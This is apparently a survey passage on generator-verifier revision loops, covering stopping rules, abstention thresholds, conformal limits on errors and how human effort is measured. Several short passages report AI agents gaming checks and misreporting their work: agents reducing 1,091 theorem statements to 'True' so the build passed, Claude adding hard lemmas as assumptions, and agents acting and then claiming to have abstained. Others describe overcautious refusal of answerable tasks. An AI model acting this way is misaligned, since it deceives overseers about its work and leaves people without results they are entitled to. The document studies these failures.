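The boundary also applies to a loop that revises only the drafts its verifier flags, with Q as the share of flagged drafts that are correct. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), about 12% of the flagged answers were correct, and a retry repaired about 12% of the wrong ones. The paper's projected gains imply a damage rate of about 75%, so the boundary is 0.14. Q was barely below it, and no retry policy did significantly better than a single attempt. With 540 retries, a perfect detector would have added at most 58 correct answers, while perfect repair would have added about 415. Once a verifier flags mostly wrong answers, improving the revisions can help more than improving the verifier.

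### From votes to a decision

The controller doesn't know whether a particular draft is correct, so it works with a *belief*, b, the estimated probability that it is. The belief starts at the share of first drafts that were correct in earlier data. After M votes, of which S are acceptances, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the draft is correct by

[(1 − ρ1)/ρ0]^S × [ρ1/(1 − ρ0)]^(M − S).

The expected gain from one more revision is (1 − b)α − bβ. Wu and colleagues' rule revises if this gain is positive, which happens when b is below b*, and otherwise returns the draft. A builder can also require a minimum gain τ to justify running another round, which lowers the boundary to (α − τ)/(α + β). With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the boundary falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

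In the experiment with the altered problems, 70% of first drafts were correct. The verifier accepted wrong drafts at a rate of ρ0 = 0.364 and rejected correct ones at a rate of ρ1 = 0.177, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by 2.26 and each rejection multiplies them by 0.28. Revision fixed wrong drafts at a rate of α = 0.320 and broke correct ones at a rate of β = 0.786, so revising a draft improves the chance of a correct answer only if the draft's probability of being correct is below 0.289.

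| Acceptances out of 8 | Belief that the first draft is correct | Expected change from revising | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | +27 points | revise |
| 4 | 27% | +2 points | revise |
| 5 | 75% | −51 points | return |
| 6 | 96% | −74 points | return |

The $75 answer received four acceptances, which put the belief that it was correct at 27%. This was just below the boundary, so the rule would have revised it. Before the next votes, the belief that the revised draft was correct would be 0.27 × (1 − 0.786) + 0.73 × 0.320, or 29%. Six acceptances would then raise it to 81%, and the rule would return the wrong answer of $40. The rule is meant to be right on average, and it cannot recover from two misleading sets of votes in a row.

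The rule also compares only two actions, returning the current draft and revising it once more. It does not account for several rounds ahead or include the option of going back to an earlier draft. It always returns a draft, even when the belief that the draft is correct is 30%, so returning no answer requires a separate rule.

### Tests of the stopping rule

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on recorded runs with eight votes per draft and up to five revisions. In the *stress* setting, the generator revised from an altered copy of the problem and sampled at a higher temperature. In the *favourable* setting, it revised from the correct problem at the usual temperature. The table shows the stress results for Qwen2.5-3B on 500 GSM8K problems.

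| Policy | Correct final answers | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first draft | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop at a majority of votes | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Stop at seven of eight votes | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| Always revise once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stopping rule with estimated rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Stopping rule with the true rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

The stopping rule beat five forced revisions by 60.6 percentage points, but almost any cautious policy would do so in a setting built to make revisions harmful. It scored 2.2 points higher than returning the first draft, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the experiment does not establish that revising helped.

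The rule also did better with estimated rates than with the true ones. The estimated ρ0 was about 0.19 too low. With that value and the other rates unchanged, the belief for a first draft with four acceptances is 71% instead of 27%, so the rule returns the draft. The estimation error probably made the rule more cautious in borderline cases, where caution happened to help. When Wu and colleagues estimated the error rates from labelled drafts, the score was 69.0%.

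One likely reason the true rates did worse is that the formula treats the eight votes as independent. If a model repeats the same mistake each time it judges a draft, four rejections are weaker evidence than the formula assumes, and the belief should stay closer to the original 70%.

Wu and colleagues also tried other models and tasks. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and BFCL tests whether models call software tools correctly. The last column gives results for a fallback rule that keeps the earlier draft unless a new one wins by a large margin. All values except J are percentages of correct final outputs.

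| Setting | J | First draft | Five revisions | Stopping rule | Keep-best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 0.39 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress | 0.46 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stress | 0.23 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral-7B, stress | 0.18 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, stress | 0.03 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 0.77 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
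| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL single calls | 0.07 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

The J for MATH-500 follows from the reported error rates, although the paper elsewhere gives 0.22. The stopping rule scored higher than returning the first draft in two settings, the same in two and lower in three. In the favourable setting, where the damage rate was 2%, five revisions did better than any of the cautious policies.

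These models have between three and eight billion parameters, and four of the seven settings use deliberately mismatched prompts and have damage rates from 79% to 94%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model breaks a correct draft when its prompt is right. In the FORGE runs with Claude Opus 4.8, no check that had passed later failed, which suggests a much lower damage rate when the verifier's messages are precise.

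The assumption that the rates stay constant also fails in these data. Using the first-round rates, the equation predicts that repeated revision in the stress setting should level off at 29% correct, but the observed share fell to about 12%. In the favourable setting, it predicts 94% correct after five rounds, but the observed share was only 87.5% because the repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. The rate falls because revision fixes the easy errors first, as it does in loops with perfect verifiers.

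The stopping rule works less well when conditions change suddenly. In another experiment, a length limit cut off many first drafts, and two revisions raised the share of correct answers from 45% to 87%. The researchers then began altering the problem, and by the sixth round the share had dropped to 12%. Stopping every run after the second revision would have given 87%, but the stopping rule reached only 69% because the rates measured in the first round did not predict the change.

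### When the votes carry almost no information

The stopping rule did worst with Llama-3-8B as the verifier. It voted to accept correct drafts 39% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, so J was 0.03. Out of eight votes, correct drafts received an average of 3.1 acceptances and wrong ones 2.9.

Wu and colleagues estimated the error rates without labels by assuming that the vote counts come from two groups of drafts and finding the two acceptance rates that fit best. This works if the groups differ clearly. If they overlap almost completely, many pairs of rates fit about equally well, and the procedure may separate the drafts by a difference unrelated to correctness. The true ρ1 was 0.609, but the estimate was 0.27 with 120 drafts and 0.077 with 300.

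The error reversed decisions. When the verifier accepts a draft three times out of eight, the true rates put the belief that the draft is correct at about 80%, well above the 5.1% boundary below which the rule revises. Under the estimated ρ1, a correct draft would almost never receive five rejections, so the belief falls to 0.2% and the rule revises. Wu and colleagues write that the error inflated the belief, but under their formula the error lowers it, which also fits the excessive revising.

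In a simplified version of the loop, the number of calibration samples needed to get the decision right grows as 1/(J²Δ²), where Δ is the size of the expected gain or loss. For the same Δ, a verifier with J = 0.04 needs 100 times as much data as one with J = 0.4. Errors in the estimates are less harmful when Δ is large. The estimate of Mistral's ρ0 was off by 0.66, but revisions were so harmful that the decision seldom changed, and the score was within half a point of the score obtained with the true rates.

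For verifiers with a J near zero, Wu and colleagues propose the keep-best rule, which doesn't use estimated rates. The loop stores the first draft and its number of acceptances. A later draft replaces the stored one only if it has at least δ more acceptances, and the loop returns whichever draft is stored at the end. With eight votes and δ = 5, no revision can replace a draft that received four acceptances, because it would need nine. The rule would have kept the $75 answer, because the $40 answer received only two more acceptances.

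A wrong draft rarely wins by such a margin by chance. With the Llama verifier, a wrong draft has about a 0.6% chance of replacing a correct one in each comparison, or less than 3% over five rounds. In that setting the rule scored 79.3%, while choosing the draft with the most votes scored 45 points less. These probabilities assume independent votes and constant error rates, so they do not apply if revisions become steadily more convincing to the verifier.

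The keep-best rule has no condition for stopping early, so it always runs all five revisions and 48 verifier calls. With Llama, its accuracy was still one point lower than that of returning the first draft, which needs no revisions or verifier calls. Wu and colleagues also chose δ = 5 by replaying the same seven settings, so performance on new tasks may be worse. If J is close to zero and the damage rate is high, not revising is the simpler fallback.

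### Calibrating the rule

Wu and colleagues' data and results suggest the following procedure for a builder who wants to use the stopping rule.

1. Run the loop on a sample of tasks and revise every first draft, including those the verifier accepts. Otherwise there will be too few revised correct drafts to estimate β, and the ones available will be those the verifier disliked.
2. Label up to 300 pairs of drafts from before and after a revision. The share of wrong drafts that became correct estimates α, and the share of correct drafts that became wrong estimates β.
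3. Collect repeated votes on the same drafts. Wu and colleagues used 16 per draft for calibration. Since the drafts already have labels, use those to measure ρ0 and ρ1. A test suite gives the same verdict every time, so one vote is enough and labels are the only option.
4. Compare the acceptance rates for correct and wrong drafts on labelled examples that played no part in the estimates. If the interval for J includes zero, don't use the stopping rule.
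5. Calculate the expected gain at both ends of the uncertainty in the rates. If its sign changes, collect more labels, or keep the earlier draft until there are enough.
6. Replay the rule on tasks that played no part in the estimates, and compare it with returning the first draft, a fixed number of revisions, and the keep-best rule. Wu and colleagues rotated through five parts of their data, using four to estimate the rates and the fifth to test.

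Even 300 pairs may leave the boundary uncertain. If 70% of the first drafts are correct, only 90 pairs can be used to estimate α. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the 95% margins are about eight percentage points for α and four for β, so the boundary could be from about 0.45 to 0.83. That range is narrow enough if most beliefs are near 0 or 1, but not if many are near 0.6.

If later rounds are also labelled, α and β can be estimated separately for each round, which would have revealed the fall in the repair rate in the favourable setting. As with the budget, new measurements are needed when the model, verifier, revision prompt or type of task changes.

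### Stopping rules that make other assumptions

If the controller can measure quality directly and keep the best draft, a revision can waste money but cannot make the result worse. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied this case with programs that they scored for speed and memory use. They assume that each round has a fixed cost and that improvements shrink as the score rises. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. On 50 test problems, this policy balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four weights they gave to quality. The result depends on a trusted score. If the score came from a verifier that often accepts wrong answers, keeping the highest-scoring draft could preserve a mistake.

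Other rules end revision when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that repeated revisions of scientific writing make large changes at first, then settle around a style the model tends to produce. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) stops once several successive answers have nearly the same meaning. These rules need no labels and can avoid pointless rounds, but a model can settle on a wrong answer as easily as a right one. The second paper also added a quality check, but found the full policy counterproductive.

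A judge whose absolute scores are unreliable may still detect when quality begins to fall. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a model repeatedly revised advice for rice farmers, and experts found that quality peaked and then declined. Model judges scored the advice 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the experts did, but the best judge placed the peak within one round of the experts' choice in 87.5% of cases. The worst judge, at 12.5%, was the model that had written the advice. This is a single case study, but it supports using a different model as the judge and returning to an earlier draft when scores decline. *CyberCorrect* (2026) includes such a rollback in its loop.

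*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) does not assume anything about how the drafts in a run depend on each other. Its method allows for a generator that exploits the verifier's weaknesses and for error rates that change from round to round, but it needs complete labelled runs from the same system on the same kind of task.

For each new draft, the method compares the verifier's recent scores with those of labelled wrong drafts from the same round of earlier runs to calculate an *e-value*, a number that averages at most 1 when the draft is wrong. A wrong draft therefore reaches an e-value of 100 at most 1% of the time. If a loop has ten rounds and accepts the first draft to reach 100, it stops on a wrong draft with probability at most 10%.

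An e-value cannot exceed the number of labelled wrong drafts plus one. A threshold of 100 therefore requires at least 99 labelled wrong drafts for every round, and more in practice, because few drafts will reach the maximum. A second set of labelled runs can relax the threshold while keeping the guarantee. Hegazy and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and protein design, so it is still unknown whether it is useful for language-model loops.

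The 10% limit is a share of all runs, including those that accept nothing. If the loop accepted a draft in only 20% of runs, half of those drafts could be wrong within the limit. *E-valuator* (2025) uses related statistics to control the opposite error. It flags runs that seem likely to fail and limits how often it flags one that would have succeeded. This protects good runs from early termination but doesn't limit how many wrong outputs get through.

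## Deciding when to return no answer

When a loop stops revising, it can return its last draft, an earlier draft that the verifier rated higher, or no answer. The right choice depends on how likely the draft is to be correct and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and silence is worth 0. If a draft is correct with probability p, returning it is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than 0 only if

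p > c/(1 + c).

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and abstaining scores 0, then at c = 1 the loop should answer when the draft is more likely right than wrong. The probability of being right that it needs before answering rises to 90% at c = 9 and to 99% at c = 99. Abstaining often deserves a negative score, because someone else then has to do the task. If abstaining scores s, the threshold becomes (c + s)/(1 + c), so with c = 9 and s = −0.5 it falls from 90% to 85%.

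An output that the verifier accepts may still fall below the threshold for returning it. Suppose c = 9, which sets the threshold at 90%, and the verifier has ρ0 = 0.05 and ρ1 = 0.1. The loop should return accepted outputs if half of all attempts are correct, but not if only one in ten is, because then only 67% of accepted outputs are correct. A 90% threshold would also have blocked the wrong answer of $40 in Wu and colleagues' example, which had an estimated 81% chance of being correct.

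### Coverage and error rate

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers given, but it also lowers coverage. Suppose a loop has finished 100 tasks. It gives 40 of the final drafts a 95% chance of being correct, 30 an 80% chance, 20 a 50% chance and 10 a 20% chance, and these estimates are accurate.

| Lowest chance at which it answers | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Value at c = 1 | Value at c = 9 |
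|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 20 |
| 80% | 70% | 62 | 8 | 11% | 54 | −10 |
| 50% | 90% | 72 | 18 | 20% | 54 | −90 |
| 20% | 100% | 74 | 26 | 26% | 48 | −160 |

The loop should answer only the 40 safest tasks at c = 9 and at least the 70 safest at c = 1, where answering the next 20 as well makes no difference.

Limiting the average error rate is a different goal from maximising value. A limit of 12% would allow the loop to answer 70 tasks, because the 40 safest answers keep the average low. But at c = 9, the other 30 answers would turn a gain of 20 into a loss of 10.

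### What systems do when the rounds run out

*CHOPS* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer-service assistant that always gives an answer. A language model acts as the verifier, scoring each proposed reply or account change from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the system tries again using the verifier's reasons, for up to five rounds, with a lower pass mark each time. If every round fails, a model picks one of the earlier answers.

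With GPT-4 writing the answers and GPT-3.5 checking them, the assistant was right on 98% of account requests and 99% of questions about the user guides, compared with 86% and 83% for GPT-4 alone. Even so, lowering the pass mark in later rounds is hard to justify. The tasks that reach those rounds are mostly hard, so the system should require stronger evidence there. A lower mark could also let through an account change that the same verifier would have blocked in round one.

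*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard fixed. Its system checks a chatbot's reply against a set of safety policies. If the checker flags the reply, a second model rewrites it using the text of the policies it seems to violate, and the same checker assesses the new version. If the reply is still flagged after the last permitted rewrite, the system returns a refusal instead. This protects users only from violations the checker detects. The checker also selects the examples used to train the rewriter, so the rewriter could learn to produce replies with violations the checker misses.

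In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested a system that abstains when a model and a verifier repeatedly disagree. They altered questions about images and documents so that about half had no supported answer, for example by hiding the relevant page. The model proposed an answer, and the verifier could approve it, abstain or ask for a revision. If the two still disagreed after three rounds, the system abstained. The table shows results for 1,526 document questions. The second and the last two columns of percentages were calculated from the reported rates.

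| System | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 67% | 2% | 17% | 91% | 60% |
| Alone, with a warning about wrong answers | 65% | 9% | 71% | 63% | 43% |
| One check by a verifier | 46% | 42% | 85% | 38% | 34% |
| Up to three rounds | 46% | 42% | 83% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-5 alone | 63% | 1% | 2% | 99% | 65% |
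| Alone, with a warning about wrong answers | 61% | 7% | 53% | 72% | 53% |
| One check by a verifier | 56% | 21% | 69% | 57% | 47% |
| Up to three rounds | 60% | 10% | 49% | 73% | 55% |

The error rates are high partly because so many of the questions have no answer. The extra rounds of checking didn't help Sonnet. With GPT-5, they recovered some correct answers, but the system also answered many more questions it should have declined. For GPT-5, a prompt that stressed the consequences of wrong answers did about as well as three rounds of checking. The prompt is also much cheaper, so it is worth trying first.

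*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a separate limit on rejections for each level of a task: the overall requirement, the plan and the individual steps. Each level has its own verifier. When a level reaches its limit, the system abstains and reports the level and the evidence the verifier examined. For a software repair, it might report that the second edit failed because the patch does not apply. The system would keep the edits it had already accepted.

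In their pilot, Afoud and Wu gave five questions, each requiring four linked facts, to an agent using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without checks, the agent answered none of them and ran until it reached a limit on steps or tokens. With checks on the steps and the final answer, it was right in eight of ten runs and abstained in two. The second run of each question repeated the first exactly, so the agent answered four of the five questions correctly. The checked agent also had a rule against repeating an action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this may explain much of the improvement. Neither version gave a wrong answer, so the pilot can't show whether the checks would catch one.

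The level named in an abstention may not be where the fault began. In one run with a plan, the second step returned the wrong person and the third built on that mistake, but both passed their checks. The run ended during the fourth step. The fault was in the plan, but the pilot had no working verifier at that level, between the steps and the final answer. An abstention should therefore report where the loop stopped without claiming that the error arose there.

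### Answering only what survives a challenge

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only the questions it is likely to get right. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a form of it in which one model, the *prover*, defends its answer to a multiple-choice question against another, the *verifier*. The prover supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. If the verifier challenges a claim, the prover defends it or changes its answer. The system counts an answer as safe to return only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

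The table shows results on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. The last column applies the abstention rule's scoring with c = 9.

| Method | Coverage | Right among answers returned | Right among answers withheld | Value per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked by Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | −44 |
| The same pair, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 0 |
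| Sonnet 4.6, if eight samples all agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6, if it passes both of the last two tests | 54% | 96.3% | 68.1% | 34 |
| GPT-5.4, checked by GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked by Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 42 |

For Sonnet, agreement among eight samples gave higher coverage and accuracy than a debate with at least one challenge, but took eight model calls instead of about six. Combining the two tests worked better than using either alone because they miss different errors. The debate flagged eight of the 12 questions on which all eight samples gave the same wrong answer.

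The same Sonnet and Haiku models failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Only 15.2% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 22.3% of those it withheld. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to Haiku lacking the knowledge to challenge claims on the hardest questions. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

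They describe such a reversal as a warning sign that can be detected without correct answers, but comparing the accuracy of the two groups requires knowing which answers were right. A builder therefore needs a labelled sample of the hard tasks as well as the easy ones.

### Giving up partway through an answer

A system can save computation by abstaining before it finishes a draft. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have the system decide after every token whether to continue. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and abstaining gets r. This is equivalent to the earlier scoring with r = c/(1 + c), so r = 0.9 corresponds to c = 9.

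1. The *value* of a partial answer is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues.
2. Stopping earns r, while continuing to the end earns the value on average. The rule stops when the value falls below r.
3. To estimate the value, the researchers run the model on many problems and save its internal state at every token. They label each state according to whether that run ended with a correct answer.
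4. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the state.
5. On new problems, the network estimates the value after each token. The builder sets the stopping threshold on held-out data, usually to obtain a chosen abstention rate.

If the estimates are exact, this rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, or as deciding whether to abstain from the question alone. It may still stop too early. Suppose r = 0.6 and the value is 0.5, but the next step will show whether the approach works, and the value will then become 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The rule stops and earns 0.6. Waiting for that step, and stopping only if the value falls to 0.1, would earn 0.75 on average. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is the best possible only when the underlying model already answers as well as any model could.

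They tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. The table shows the share of submitted answers that were correct.

| Model | Answering everything | Declining 90% of problems | Best other method at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 75% |

Out of 100 problems, Qwen would submit ten answers and get about nine right. It would withhold 56 of its 57 wrong answers, but also 34 of its 43 correct ones. At c = 9 this is barely worthwhile, with a total value of 1. Phi-3 would still lose 26 points on its ten answers, so it should decline every problem at this value of c.

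The method needs enough labelled runs to train the network and access to the model's internal states, which commercial services often don't provide. If a sound verifier checks every finished answer, wrong answers never reach the user, and stopping early only saves computation. In these experiments, the method stopped during the first half of the answer on average.

### Limiting the error rate among released answers

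*Conformal* methods use labelled examples to choose a release threshold with a guaranteed limit on errors, even if the model's confidence scores are not accurate probabilities. In a simple version, the builder calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the system withholds every answer. To show with 95% confidence that a single threshold has an error rate below 5%, the builder needs about 60 examples above it with no errors, and more if testing several thresholds. The guarantee holds only if future tasks resemble the labelled ones.

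That assumption fails when the model keeps learning during use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method for this case. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations.

1. The model answers each question five times. The share of answers that agree with the most common one becomes a confidence score, which the builder calibrates on held-out data.
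2. The system sets 15 candidate thresholds for this score and gives each an evidence value of 1.
3. After each question, the verifier's verdict updates every threshold that would have released the answer. A pass raises its evidence and a failure lowers it.
4. The system certifies a threshold once its evidence is high enough. A threshold with too high an error rate has only a small chance of ever getting there.
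5. The system uses the most permissive certified threshold for the next question, and abstains if there is none.

Suppose the limit is 10%. In a simplified version with fixed steps, a pass could multiply the evidence by 1.05 and a failure by 0.55. If exactly 10% of answers failed, the evidence would stay at 1 on average. To limit the total risk of certifying an unsafe threshold to 5%, the evidence would have to reach about 493, which takes 128 passes in a row. One failure cancels about 12 passes. The actual method adjusts the step sizes as it gathers data.

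The guarantee holds throughout the system's use, but it allows the error rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It assumes that answers with higher confidence fail less often, that the model changes only between questions, and that the error rate at each threshold doesn't drift too quickly. It limits errors as a share of released answers, whereas the e-value method in the previous section limits them as a share of all runs.

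The verifier must be deterministic, and the guarantee covers only the failures that the verifier detects. If the verifier misses 80% of wrong answers, as the spreadsheet check did, a measured failure rate of 5% could mean that 25% of released answers are wrong. The method is of little use when the verdict is available before release, because the system can then withhold every answer that fails. It is more useful when the verdict comes after release.

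The method released between 29% and 72% of answers on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, science and mathematics questions, and never exceeded the chosen limit in the main tests. With the limit set at 20%, it released 39% of answers to the medical exam questions in MedQA. Of those, 11% failed the check, compared with 31.5% of all answers. One standard conformal method released no answers on six of the eight sets.

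Khosravi and Huo report that, of ten methods, only theirs stayed within the limit and still answered in every test. Their results contradict the claim that it answered in every test, because it refused every question in 9 of the 16 tests where the questions were deliberately reordered. Refusing may be the safe response to a sudden change, but it leaves the hospital without an assistant.

### Whether agents know when not to act

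An agent that uses tools can cause harm before it decides to abstain. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ by a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

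| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, have almost the same score, but Gemini more often acts when it shouldn't, while Opus more often fails to complete tasks that it should. Across the models, those that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining. Agents were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only involved retrieving information.

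Contradictions were especially difficult. Agents got both tasks right in 67% of pairs where the change removed a necessary tool, but in only 28% of pairs where sources conflicted. Madhusudhan and colleagues found a similar difference with documents: Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 86% of questions when the evidence was missing and 38% when it was contradictory. A builder should therefore have the verifier compare sources explicitly instead of relying on the generator to detect a conflict.

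The agents abstained openly in 59.9% of runs on tasks they should have declined. In 17.8% they stopped without explaining that they had not completed the task, in 19.7% they went ahead, and in 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have abstained. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

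When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already given the agent that information. The controller can prevent some of this harm by separating tools that read information from tools that change something, and blocking the second group until all checks have passed.

### What an abstention should contain

A useful abstention makes clear that there is no answer and why. If the loop for the patient rule had to give up, it could return the following:

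| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | No policy returned |
| Failed condition | Ana can still open Carl's record, which the policy should prevent |
| Where the loop stopped | Round 6, during the test requests |
| Obstacle | The schema has no attribute linking a record to a patient |
| Changes already made | None |

The status should be a separate field that other software can read, so that it doesn't treat an explanation as an answer. The controller should fill in the changes from its log of tool calls, because an agent may report that it did nothing when it did act. If the system includes the last draft, it should label that draft as rejected. A person who takes over can then start from the missing attribute instead of repeating six rounds.

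### Signs of too much abstaining

A system that abstains too often can look very reliable, because its users see only the answers it returns. Someone has to label the withheld drafts to find out how many were correct. In the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, 90.7% of them were, so returning them would have been slightly better even at c = 9.

The builder should regularly label a random sample of withheld drafts, with extra examples from just below the threshold. If the share of correct drafts just below the threshold exceeds c/(1 + c), the threshold is too strict. The share across all withheld drafts can be lower than c/(1 + c) even when the threshold is too strict, because it includes many drafts that should have been rejected.

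The builder should also include tasks known to have an answer. Sonnet 4.5 declined 42% of the answerable document questions with a verifier and 2% without one. Its share of correct answers fell by 21 percentage points, so about half of the additional refusals replaced correct answers.

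## Dividing the work between the loop and people

When a loop abstains, someone has to finish the task or decide to drop it. Even when the loop completes a task, someone has to say what the output is for, check that the specification matches that purpose, and judge whatever the verifier can't. This work can take longer than dealing with failed runs, but a log of the loop's rounds doesn't record it.

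### The work that remains

| Job | Example from the patient-records policy | Would better models reduce it? | Would better verifiers reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the intent | Decide whether a parent may open a child's record | Slightly, by asking better questions | No |
| Approving the specification | Confirm that the rule covers only a patient's own records | Yes, by making fewer translation errors | Partly, by detecting rules that cannot be right |
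| Rescuing stuck runs | Add a missing link between records and patients | Yes | Yes, by locating faults more precisely |
| Judging what no verifier covers | Decide whether patients will understand a refusal | Partly, as judges with measured error rates | Yes, if someone can turn the judgement into a check |

Better models and verifiers cannot determine what an organisation wants. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a largely automatic pipeline that turned a logic textbook into a Lean library. The pipeline still needed experts to resolve genuine ambiguities and problems that required understanding the whole project.

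Approving a specification takes less work when a trusted version already exists. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate the core of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. In the first translation, the agents reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the code still built without errors. Other agents found these faults by comparing the translation with the Rocq original. A sentence such as "patients may see their own records" has no formal original to compare its translation with, so a person has to approve the translation.

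People may also want to do some of the work themselves. *Lea* (2026) cites a survey in which 81.7% of students and researchers preferred full or partial human control over formalisation. Two thirds wanted to keep control of the strategy and delegate the mechanical work.

### Why leverage is a poor measure of human effort

Leverage, the ratio of automatic to human correction prompts, was 10 for Mondal and colleagues' router translation and 6 for their network. The translation took 20 automatic prompts and 2 human prompts. If a better model had needed only 4 automatic prompts and 1 human prompt, the person would have written half as many prompts, but leverage would have fallen to 4. With no human prompts, leverage would be undefined. Vague rejection messages raise leverage, because every wasted round adds an automatic prompt.

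The ratio of automatic to human prompts also depends on what counts as an automatic prompt. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, Ilin (2026) describes supervising AI tools that used Lean to prove a theorem about charged plasma. Ilin sent 229 prompts, and the coding agent, Claude Code, took 27,186 turns, or about 119 per human prompt. Most of those turns were not responses to a rejection. An automated routine that criticised, extended and cleaned up the proof ran for 122 documented cycles, and counting those cycles instead of turns gives a ratio of about 0.5. Neither ratio includes the time Ilin spent supervising, which was roughly 50 hours, or about 13 minutes per prompt.

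Leverage also gives "continue" the same weight as a prompt that needs far more expertise. When Claude found a lemma hard to prove, it often added the lemma to the theorem as an assumption. After four days the theorem had 42 assumptions, compared with 12 in the final version. Lean accepted this code, although each unnecessary assumption weakened the theorem. Ilin recognised the problem and told Claude to prove the lemmas instead.

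Leverage also doesn't count work done before the first draft. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports about 500 hours of supervised work on a Lean library for statistical learning theory. The agent failed about 70% of the time when its instructions didn't point to existing lemmas. A structured document with the exact theorem, the relevant lemmas, a detailed proof plan and limits on the agent's actions cut failures on the first attempt to about 15%. Such a document reduces the number of correction prompts, but someone has to write it. The agent proved only about 15% of the library's declarations alone. It worked from a full proof in ordinary language for about another 40%, so a declaration could need no corrections and still take a lot of human work.

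### What to log instead

Here is an invented log of 100 tasks. An *intervention* is any human action during a run that changes the prompt, draft, specification or budget.

| Outcome | Tasks | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without help | 60 | 0 |
| Accepted after help | 20 | 30 |
| Abandoned | 20 | 25 |

The loop needed 55 interventions for 80 accepted outputs, or 0.69 each. The total includes 25 interventions in abandoned runs, which must be counted because people spent time on those too. The loop finished 60% of runs unaided. Dividing by accepted outputs instead of all tasks would give 75%, but that would leave out the failures.

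Suppose people spent 300 minutes writing and approving specifications, 220 on interventions and 480 reviewing 80 accepted outputs. The total is 1,000 minutes, or 12.5 per accepted output, so the loop saves time only if doing the task by hand takes longer than that. Halving intervention time would save 110 minutes, while halving review time would save 240. A team that recorded only prompts wouldn't know how long review took, so it would probably try to shorten a part of the work that takes less time.

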